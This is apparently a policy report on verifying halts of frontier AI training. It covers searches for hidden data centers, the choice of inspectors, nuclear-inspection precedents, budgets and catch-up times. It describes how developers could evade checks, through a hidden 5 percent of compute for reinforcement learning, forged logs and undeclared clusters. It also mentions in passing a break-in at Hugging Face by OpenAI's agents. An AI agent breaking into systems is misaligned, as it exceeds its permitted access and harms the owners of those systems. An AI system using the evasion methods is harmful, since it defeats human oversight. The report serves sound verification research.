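For an honest building, the same calculation with 0.05 in place of 0.6, and 0.95 in place of 0.4, gives about 0.7 percent.

| Buildings to visit | Honest buildings on the list | Chance the hidden site is on it | Inspector-days for the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20,000 | 100% | 40,000 |
| At least one signal | 2,850 | 94% | 5,700 |
| At least two signals | 145 | 65% | 290 |
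| All three signals | 2 or 3 | 22% | About 5 |

The list of buildings with at least two signals is short enough for random visits to be useful. If the verifier visited 120 of them and 36 of the known sites, all chosen at random, it would have about a 53 percent chance of catching a run at an undeclared site and a 54 percent chance of catching one at a known site. The evader would therefore gain almost nothing by choosing one over the other. Without the signals, the verifier would have at best about a 1.5 percent chance of catching an evader who picks the safer option.

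The verifier can add reports from people in the same way. If whistleblowers and intelligence each have an independent 30 percent chance of exposing the hidden site, the chance that all the methods miss it is 0.47 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 23 percent, so the verifier's chance of catching it rises to 77 percent.

The benefit of combining the three signals depends on how independent they are. A data center buried beside a power plant might hide both its heat and its electricity use. In the worst case, all three signals flag the same buildings, and the verifier learns no more from three than from one. It would then have 1,000 legitimate buildings to check and time for 300, so even if it spent no time on the known sites, its chance of finding the hidden one would be only about 18 percent. A fourth signal of a different kind, such as a tip from an electrician, would help more than a sharper satellite image.

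Nearly all of the 120 visits would be to buildings whose owners were hiding nothing. If visits were random and routine in every country, receiving one would be less of an insult. The verifier could also replace some visits to known sites with cameras and meters, and use the time saved to search for undeclared ones.

### Searching for one company's hidden compute

When only Developer A has to stop, the search is for any data center it is renting, which may be in plain view. Satellites lose most of their value, because they can find a data center but can't show who is using it. Epoch AI often can't tell which company uses a site even after studying it closely.

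In exchange, the verifier has far fewer places to check. Suppose A's payments, investments, partners and former staff lead to 200 buildings instead of 20,000. Visiting them all would take 400 inspector-days, leaving 200 inspector-days for the 20 known sites, which might be every site A uses. The same inspectors could cover only part of a shortlist in the worldwide search, but here they could visit every building connected to A. Many of the visits would be unnecessary because the owner's customer accounts would show whether A uses the building.

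A short halt narrows the search further. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from plan to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so A couldn't build a secret one during a 100-day halt. The verifier would only have to consider buildings that already existed or were nearly finished. In a worldwide halt lasting years, it would also have to watch for new construction, which is what satellites detect best.

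Rahman's grades for whistleblower programs also favor the narrower halt. Rahman rates these programs "high" against private companies, such as A, and "low" against governments, which are the hardest opponents in a worldwide halt. A's employees live under laws that can protect and reward whistleblowers. They can also leave for B or C, which would gladly report a competitor for cheating.

The search stays small only if investigators can link A's hidden compute to A. If a foreign government secretly lent the company a cluster, there might be no rent to trace or landlord to question. The verifier would then have to search that whole country without the rights of entry that a worldwide agreement would have given it.

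## Choosing who does the checking

Rights of entry depend on the verifier. California's attorney general can sue a company in San Francisco but has no authority in Shenzhen, and a Chinese inspector could enter an American data center only under a treaty. The choice of verifier also affects who will believe the result. The table roughly compares four candidates.

| Verifier | Legal powers | Technical skill | Exposure of trade secrets | Independence | Whose confidence it can win |
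|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulator | Can demand records and punish lies, within its own country | Has to compete with AI companies for staff | Low, because officials answer to domestic law | Good towards the company, weak towards its own government | The public at home and the company's domestic competitors |
| Private auditors or embedded evaluators | Whatever a contract or licence gives them | High, though few people have it | Moderate, under confidentiality agreements | Weak if the company can choose, pay or dismiss them | Customers, investors and the public, if the terms are good |
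| Inspectors from a rival state | Treaty rights only | High, since the state can send its best people | Severe | Complete, but with a motive to find fault | Their own government |
| International agency | Treaty rights, and reports to member states | Nobody has built it yet | Considerable, with staff from many countries | Good if no member controls its staff or budget | Countries that can't send inspectors themselves |

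### What a regulator can demand at home

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

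SB 53 gives the state no right to enter a data center and no power to order a training run to stop. At most, the law could help enforce a company's self-imposed halt. Large developers have to follow their own frameworks, so a company that had promised in its framework to stop at the trigger would break the law by continuing. But the company could rewrite the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 1 percent of the roughly $140 million it would cost to rent chips for a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

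The EU AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and ask for access to its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can make the developer withdraw a model from the European market.

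These powers reach American companies because they sell in Europe. But the Act largely exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, and a forbidden training run would happen during that period. The Commission would have little to act on if a developer under a halt trained in secret and released nothing.

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for US regulation, eight days apart. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan can't block a model's deployment. Under Anthropic's plan, which resembles the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. The institute also found that most of what OpenAI's plan depends on, including definitions of thresholds and institutions to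 do the assessing, doesn't exist yet.

Amodei's November outline explicitly covers training. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes its main provisions. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Every frontier company would have to give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block internal training as well as commercial releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

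That would give a regulator most of what it needs to enforce a halt on one developer. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secretive. Lifland supports the power to block but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. A halt with an agreed trigger would need less judgment at the start, because a model either passes the test or doesn't, but the hard judgments would return when the company asked to resume.

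*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei would also let states go further than federal law in most areas. California could then demand job logs from a halted developer even if Congress didn't, though the company might have to answer to two regulators who interpret the same logs differently.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

A regulator that lacks technical staff can rely on outsiders who have them. So far, American companies have let such outsiders in voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump has adopted for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

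1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". A company could dismiss an auditor who found a forbidden training run without breaking any law, though it would be breaking a promise.

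Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can watch models during training and talk to staff, so they have deeper access than most outside auditors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they are needed because evaluators used to do most of their testing shortly before release, which was too late to catch incidents that arose much earlier in development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Verifying a halt poses the same problem, because a verifier who sees only released models will learn about a secret training run months after it ends, if ever.

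Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows how much an evaluator's access can change in a few weeks. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for a summary published in September, it worked mainly from information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summary. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six of them now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

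The developer can still redact parts of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. An outside reader can therefore learn what METR concluded but can't check much of the reasoning.

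This matters because the company and its evaluators don't always agree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a halt had been set to begin at that threshold, Anthropic and its evaluators could have disagreed about whether it had begun, and the public would have lacked much of the evidence needed to judge who was right.

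Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with "No." Amodei had called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and that its staff are too close to the industry. METR has disclosed connections that would probably require an accountant to step aside: some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

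Gyges's criticism came a month before the access began. The freedom to publish answers part of it, but Anthropic still decides whether the arrangement continues. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises a similar concern about the whole approach, which it says "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

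Money is another difficulty. Anthropic is also bringing in the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic's June plan, as summarised by The Decoder, has a partial remedy. Companies would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

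For a single-developer halt, two changes would matter most. The law would have to keep the evaluators in place for as long as the halt lasted, whatever they found. The evaluators would also send their full findings to the regulator in confidence, so that the company could protect its secrets from competitors without hiding evidence from the state. Their job would have to change too, since METR has been assessing risk and acceleration, and a halt would need people to search job logs for training.

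### Inspectors from a rival state

A proposal called whole-lab inspection would extend embedded evaluation to rival governments. The United States and China would each send inspectors into the other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centers, along with read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and data on what the chips were doing. They could see about as much as a company's head of security but couldn't change anything.

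Supporters argue that the idea needs no new technology. AI companies already log experiments and computing jobs, and supporters say most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors may need little more than passwords to see these records. They could rank jobs by the compute used, ask staff about the largest ones, and have AI agents read the rest for signs of a breach.

Whole-lab inspection could start while engineers were still testing the network taps and sealed machines described earlier, because it does not have to protect secrets. The proposal is a reply to people who think a slowdown has to wait for better devices. They usually argue that countries will refuse any check that exposes their secrets, and that checks that protect secrets will take years to harden against a hostile government.

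Inspectors who see the code and the training data could also enforce finer rules than those devices can. For example, they could allow training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but forbid training that makes it a better AI researcher. They could also test a model before and after a permitted job to see whether it had become more capable. This would help with the exemptions that a long halt is likely to need.

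The most obvious objection is that inspectors could learn AI companies' secrets. Supporters reply that these companies already leak. Employees change jobs, publish papers and post breakthroughs on the company chat, and a foreign intelligence service can bribe an insider or hack the network. On this view, inspectors would learn little that their government couldn't get anyway.

That is probably too optimistic, because stealing particular files is slower and riskier than having permission to search all of them. The leak could also make the halt harder to verify. If inspectors took home methods worth a year of progress, a secret project in their country would need only a third as many chips, at the rate of improvement cited earlier. Inspections would then reduce the danger from declared companies but increase the danger from hidden clusters. Limiting inspectors to job records and the code behind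 suspicious jobs would reduce this risk, but they would be unable to check some of the finer rules.

Classified sites are harder to check. National security agencies will resist giving up an advantage in a technology they consider vital, and inspectors wouldn't visit a military data center. Supporters argue that chip factories are so hard to hide, and production records so good, that governments can know whether a secret site could hold enough chips to matter. They also argue that if a government refuses entry to a site that others can see, the refusal is grounds for pressure, including sabotage, and that countries already treat uranium enrichment plants this way.

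Neither reply quite works yet. The first needs a far more complete chip count than any that exists today, since smuggled chips alone may number more than a million. The second assumes that a refusal is suspicious, but both countries would refuse entry to their lawful classified computing sites even if they were keeping the agreement. Sabotaging a nuclear-armed state's data center could also start the kind of conflict that a halt is partly meant to prevent. A treaty could deal with classified sites separately, for instance by letting inspectors count the chips that go in and meter the power without seeing what the chips do. It could then cap the total compute at these sites below the level that would count as significant hidden compute.

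Arms control offers a precedent for resident inspectors, though they had less access than whole-lab inspection would need. Supporters cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles came closer to what they propose. For 13 years, it let up to 30 American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while their Soviet and later Russian counterparts watched a plant in Utah. But the inspectors worked at the factory gates, checking what came out, and weren't allowed to read the engineers' mail.

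A government that controls a company could also show inspectors edited copies of the company's logs and messages, and AI makes convincing fakes easier to produce. Inspectors on site could compare the logs with power meters, or ask an engineer at short notice to open a particular job. These checks would make deception harder, but the remaining risk is one reason Cankaya and others want evidence from equipment that the inspected side doesn't control.

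### How regional and international inspectors share work

The United States and China might be satisfied with inspecting each other, but that would leave out every other country. An international agency could report to all the members of an agreement, but it would be hard to find one that they all trust. The UN's scientific advisers think this difficulty makes automatic checks built into the hardware look attractive. They also suggest neutral data centers, which the parties would build and guard together. Inspectors could re-run sensitive jobs there without either side controlling the building alone.

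Nuclear inspection in Europe shows how an agency can share the work with a strong regional body. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, inspectors from the European Commission have access at all times to the places, records and people that deal with civil nuclear material. The Commission can also punish companies directly, which the IAEA can't do. The penalties range from a warning to taking away the material. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months.

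The IAEA inspects many of the same plants, because governments outside Europe wanted more than Europe's own assurance. In 1992 the two inspectorates adopted a rule of "one job, one person" to avoid doing everything twice. An inspector from either body can take a measurement, and both bodies use the result. They also share cameras, seals and laboratory work, but each draws its own conclusion.

Argentina and Brazil are a closer precedent for two rivals checking each other. Both ran enrichment programmes outside full international inspection in the 1980s, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. Their presidents first visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1991 the two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in which Brazilian inspectors check Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. An agreement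 signed the same year brought in the IAEA, which uses some of the same equipment as ABACC but reaches its own findings. Its presence reassures other countries that the two neighbours aren't covering for each other.

ABACC didn't remove the conflict over trade secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see all of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying the design was proprietary. After months of talks, the inspectors accepted a partial view that included the pipes going in and out, which let them track the uranium without studying the machines. Network taps on an AI cluster would work on the same principle.

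Argentina and Brazil had an easier task than the United States and China would. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had built a bomb, both had recently returned to civilian rule, and each had only a few sites to open to inspectors. The two countries also began inspecting each other only after several years of political contact, which suggests that a halt on AI training would be easier to verify if inspections began before anyone needed the halt.

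MIRI's draft treaty for a worldwide halt combines elements of these models. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate verification. Scher and colleagues don't expect either power to rely on that body alone, so both could run their own checks until they were satisfied. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Devices on the chips might later reduce the number of inspections and allow more kinds of work.

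A small council can change the rules quickly, which helps when algorithms keep improving. But other countries would have to admit inspectors under rules that two powers wrote, and would depend heavily on those two powers to report each other's breaches. The council could expand, and a technical body with its own inspectors could give these countries the assurance that the IAEA gives Argentina's and Brazil's neighbours.

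Chinese and Western researchers have started to work on the question together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24, examines how to turn the aims of AI governance into claims that someone can check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Whole-lab inspection would presumably belong with the first, and the cryptographic methods described earlier with the second.

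Shih and colleagues are more cautious than the supporters of whole-lab inspection. They find that some mechanisms are more developed than others, and that arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. They also want both countries to trust the research behind the tools.

### Matching the verifier to the halt

A domestic regulator may well be enough to verify a halt by a single domestic developer, if it has powers like those in Amodei's outline and evaluators the company can't remove. It can demand the most important records from the company and its cloud providers, and trade secrets stay under domestic law. B and C need little convincing that A has halted, because they are free to train whether or not A cheats.

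The public has more reason to worry, because a government may want its leading AI company to keep training, for military reasons or because so much of the stock market depends on it. It would be harder for a regulator to ignore a violation if evaluators had a legal right to publish their findings, or if employees could report to a state as well as to the federal government.

In a worldwide halt, other governments would have to suspect the home government too, because it would gain a lead over every country that had stopped if it secretly let its company train. Its regulator would report compliance whether or not the company was training, so other governments would learn almost nothing from the report. China has no reason to accept an American regulator's word about OpenAI, nor does the United States have any reason to accept a Chinese ministry's word about Huawei's data centers.

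Foreign inspectors could still use the regulator's records. Euratom and ABACC both suggest dividing the routine work while letting each party reach its own verdict. An American regulator could keep complete job logs for every large site in the country, while Chinese inspectors re-ran one job in a thousand and visited a few halls, and an international agency checked a smaller sample for everyone else. The foreign inspectors would have to choose their own samples and measure the power and traffic themselves, because a regulator helping to hide a training run would leave it out of the logs.

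## Estimating the staff, money and time each halt needs

If an American regulator, Chinese inspectors and an international agency each check their own samples, the budget has to cover three teams. Nobody seems to have published a budget for verifying either halt, so we calculated the one below ourselves.

Inspectors' time depends mainly on the number of sites, because a recount based on random sampling takes about as long for 100,000 chips as for 1,000. Each extra jurisdiction adds lawyers, translators and another negotiation over access. The other requirements grow with the amount of compute, including the equipment at each data center, the sampled work that the verifier re-runs, and the hours when chips can't do their normal jobs.

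### What existing inspectorates spend

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, or 39 percent of the operating budget. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 verification visits in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images. The visits cover just over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, so each place gets a little over two visits a year on average. Dividing the verification budget by the number of visits gives about €57,000 per visit, or nearly $70,000 at $1.20 to the euro, including the supporting laboratories, cameras and analysts.

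The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is smaller, with about 500 staff and roughly €80 million a year. It has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile of chemical weapons, and it inspects a selection of chemical plants. No member has requested a challenge inspection, so its budget is a poor guide to the cost of searching for hidden sites.

These figures transfer only roughly. IAEA visits happen two or three times a year, about 160 days apart on average, so a 100-day training run could start and finish between them. A verifier of AI chips would have to visit more often, compete with AI companies for staff, and build from nothing what the IAEA has accumulated over decades. The IAEA's regular budget also leaves out €159.4 million of operational work listed for 2026, across all its programmes, which the agency can do only if it finds extra contributions.

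The IAEA's budget also reflects what governments would agree to pay. The agency expects its workload to keep growing, but its members froze the total for 2026 and 2027, leaving it 3.8 percent a year below the original proposal. The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the budget and have increasingly missed their due dates, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June the IAEA's head warned that without significant payments soon, the agency couldn't meet its legal obligations. The same two countries would be the main subjects of a worldwide AI halt, and either could weaken the inspections just by paying late.

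### When the tools could be ready

Published estimates run from "now" to "a few years", largely because they describe different tools and different levels of assurance.

| What would be ready | When | What the estimate assumes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center inspections, records of chip shipments, restrictions applied to whole data centers | Now | Only technical obstacles count | Barnett and colleagues |
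| Cutting the fast cables between racks, or throttling them | Within a year | Governments prepare for a year beforehand | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* |
| Re-running sampled outputs | Probably within a year | Some hidden traffic may still get through | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* |
| Plan A's monitoring of licensed data centers | One to two years | The US and China cooperate and move their chips to those sites | Astral Codex Ten |
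| Checks on rules for data center computing, robust between rival states | A few years | Serious effort, under pessimistic conditions | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave their top rating to measures that face no technological hurdles, such as inspections or a shutdown. Governments could order these at once if they had the legal power and the staff. Location checks built into chips and monitoring by software got the lowest rating, which is for measures without a working prototype. Nvidia's tracking tool has since made that rating look too harsh for location checks.

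The measures that need a year may do little to slow reinforcement learning. Cutting or throttling cables blocks the heavy traffic of ordinary training, but reinforcement learning can run on much less. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that generates attempts at tasks on its monitored chips and updates the weights with a hidden 5 percent of its compute. Its author thinks that without stricter checks, training would hardly slow at all. One such check is showing that declared work accounts for over 95 percent of the chips' computing or memory, which would leave too little spare capacity for the scheme. The author had spent about a week on the question, and later became more optimistic that engineers could develop some of these checks at short notice.

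The Oxford Martin estimate is longer partly because the initiative considered a harder case. It assumed that developers could train across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might also have to cover. Under those conditions, it concluded that rules on data center computing could not be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. A treaty that left military sites to a separate arrangement might be verifiable sooner.

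Cankaya wants a system that takes weeks or months to deploy, but that is a design requirement, not a forecast. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, still lists building a fully verifiable data center among its recommendations.

Which of these dates matter depends on how long the halt lasts. For a 100-day halt on Developer A, a tool that takes a year to install is useful only if work on it began long before the trigger. Otherwise, the regulator would have to use job logs, cloud billing records and interviews, which are already available and which it could perhaps reconcile within a few weeks. In a worldwide halt lasting years, verifiers can start with crude checks and replace them as better ones become available.

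### Switching chips off in the meantime

Until the parties trust the available tools, they can turn the chips off and have inspectors read the power meters, seal the racks and return at random times.

Sealing a rack is simple, but a halt would require many seals. If a rack holds 32 H100s, the 376,000 chips on A's list would need about 11,750 seals, roughly half as many as the IAEA checked worldwide in 2025. The 50 million H100-equivalents extrapolated for the end of 2026 would need about 1.6 million. Newer racks hold more computing power, so the real number would be lower, but still far more than the IAEA handles.

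The larger cost is losing the use of the chips. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, A's chips are worth about $18 million a day, so turning them off would cost $1.8 billion for 100 days or $6.6 billion for a year. Turning off the whole world's chips would cost $2.4 billion a day at the same price, which is $240 billion for 100 days or $876 billion for a year.

Rent is a crude measure of the loss from idle chips. An H100-equivalent supplied by a newer chip may rent for less than $2 an hour, and idling so many chips would change the market price. But customers often value a service at more than the rent of the chips behind it. Google alone processed about 480 trillion tokens of text a month in late 2025, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, and rent wouldn't reflect what losing that service would mean to its users. Scher and colleagues concede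 that their worldwide agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argue that racing to superintelligence is more dangerous.

If only A's chips are shut down, the loss falls on A and its customers, but most of the loss from a worldwide shutdown would fall on people with no part in frontier AI. The five largest developers used under a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share still holds, about $610 billion of the yearly loss would come from everyone else's chips. Governments could shut down only the frontier developers' data centers, but then they would have to check that nobody was training on the chips left running.

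### A worked budget

The budget below covers the first year of each halt. In the low cases the tools work from the first day. In the high cases all the chips stay off for the whole year while engineers install and test the equipment.

The site numbers are invented, though the two low figures for other buildings come from the earlier search examples. The high figures assume that inspectors visit A's 200 linked buildings every quarter in the one-developer case, and all 20,000 candidate buildings once in the worldwide case. Every known site gets ten inspector-days a month, and a visit to any other building takes two inspector-days.

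| Assumption | One developer, low | One developer, high | Worldwide, low | Worldwide, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known sites | 20 | 40 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Visits to other buildings | 200 | 800 | 2,850 | 20,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 376,000 | 376,000 | 50 million | 50 million |
| Equipment, as a share of the chips' price | 0.01% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Chip time lost | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |

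An inspector-day costs $15,000, including analysts and laboratories. This figure is the IAEA's cost per visit divided by an assumed four or five days. Each staff post costs $240,000 a year, so the IAEA's verification budget would pay for about 860 people.

The equipment costs come from published estimates. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) puts the cost of taps at under 0.01 percent of the data center's cost for the cables leaving it, and about 0.2 to 1.5 percent for the optical cables inside. The low case for one developer includes only taps on the cables leaving the data center, because a domestic regulator can also demand the logs. Chips are priced at $30,000 per H100-equivalent, close to what an H100 and its share of a server cost in 2025. This price excludes buildings but is probably too high for newer chips.

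| First-year result | One developer, low | One developer, high | Worldwide, low | Worldwide, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector-days | 2,800 | 6,400 | 65,700 | 400,000 |
| Staff | 175 | 400 | 4,100 | 25,000 |
| Inspectors and support | $42 million | $96 million | $990 million | $6 billion |
| Equipment | $1 million | $170 million | $1.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Lost chip time | $66 million | $6.6 billion | $8.8 billion | $876 billion |
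| Total | $109 million | $6.9 billion | $11 billion | About $900 billion |

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes Plan A to interviewer Luisa Rodriguez. A summary published with the interview puts the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, with perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent added to the cost of each new data center. That falls between the equipment lines for the two worldwide cases, nearer the low one. The estimate assumes that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large sites that governments can declare, and many small sites would raise the cost.

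The cost depends far more on whether the chips can stay on than on any other assumption. If 1 percent of chip time is lost instead of all of it, the high-case cost falls from $6.9 billion to about $330 million for one developer, and from $900 billion to about $37 billion for the world. Halving the number of known sites in the worldwide high case saves only $2.7 billion, or 0.3 percent of the total.

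Even small slowdowns cost more than inspectors. If re-runs forced every chip in the world to add numbers in a fixed order, and that took 5 percent of their time, the loss would be about $44 billion a year. One day of a worldwide shutdown costs more than twice as much as a year of inspectors in the low case. For A, a year of inspectors costs about as much as two days with the chips off. A verifier should therefore nearly always send more inspectors if doing so keeps data centers running.

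Verification would cause only part of the lost chip time. The halt itself would stop A's training runs, however good the verification tools were, and A might not find enough customers to use the freed chips. If A rented them to somebody else during the halt, little chip time would be lost.

The table has no separate line for jurisdictions. An office costing $5 million a year in each of 50 countries would add $250 million to the worldwide cost, which is small compared with the other items. Recruitment may be a tighter limit than money. The worldwide low case needs nearly five times as many people as the IAEA's verification budget would support, and many of them would have to understand AI hardware. The 175 people in the low case for one developer could come from a regulator and a few auditing firms.

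Governments could avoid depending on each other's dues by charging a fee on new chips at the factory. Chip makers ship nearly 4 million H100-equivalents a month, by the earlier extrapolation, so a fee of about $20 on each would cover the inspectors in the worldwide low case and $125 in the high case. This income would end if the agreement also stopped chip production, so the parties would need to pay a year or two of the inspectors' costs into a reserve before the halt began.

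## Measuring how much delay each halt buys before others catch up

In the low cases of that budget, the first year of a worldwide halt costs about a hundred times as much as that of a single-developer halt. The extra money is meant to produce a longer delay. The delay from halting one company depends on the catch-up time, which is how long the nearest unhalted rival needs to reach the level where that company stopped.

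### How long a lead lasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so Epoch AI can compare models from different companies and years. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Earlier kinds of model had gained only 6 points a year, as Epoch AI found. Dividing a gap in points by the current rate gives a rough gap in time:

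catch-up time in months = gap in points ÷ 14 × 12

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is a little over four months of progress, so if Anthropic had halted on the release date, OpenAI would have caught up in mid-March 2027, according to the formula.

OpenAI actually drew roughly level within days, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) puts those two models at the top of the index. The formula was far off because it started from OpenAI's last public model, when OpenAI already had a better one nearly ready. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for a recent top model is about three points either way, or two and a half months of progress.

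Past leads may be a better guide. In Epoch AI's data, 12 models set records between September 2024 and April 2026 that other companies later matched. The table shows the last seven, with waiting times calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

| Record holder | Released | First match from another company | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
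| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 7, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 11, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 112 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 5, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96 days |
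| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 23, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 days |

Across all 12 cases, the median wait was about three and a half months, with a range of 16 days to seven months. The cases aren't independent, since Gemini 3 Pro alone matched four OpenAI records. But they are consistent with the formula's estimate that a typical lead provides three or four months of delay, and with the events of November, when a lead provided almost none.

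All of this leaves out unreleased models. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that an outside research system used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. A's real lead may be longer than the public scores suggest if the trigger fires on a model A hasn't released, or shorter if B also has an unreleased model. Measuring the real lead would require inside access to both companies.

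The pace could also be changing. Epoch AI's trend predicted a top score of about 168 in mid-November, and Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the very top of the predicted range. Bogaart and colleagues call this "just one data point", but Linford's newsletter mentions evaluators who think Anthropic's pace has doubled. If every developer sped up that much, a five-point gap would close in about two months instead of four. If only Anthropic did, its rivals would still need four months, and a halt on Anthropic would stop the fastest developer.

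### Rivals that the rule can't reach

In the earlier example, B must stop too once its own model passes the test. Where the rule works like that, the rival that matters is the first one beyond its reach, which for an American rule probably means a Chinese developer. (Each American company could still overshoot a little, because it stops only after its model has passed. Fable 5.2 beat the old record by five points in a single release.)

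Estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones vary by a factor of about two. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed on the index by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. In a later comparison, it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits the four-month figure, since it scored 157 in July, a level OpenAI had first passed in March.

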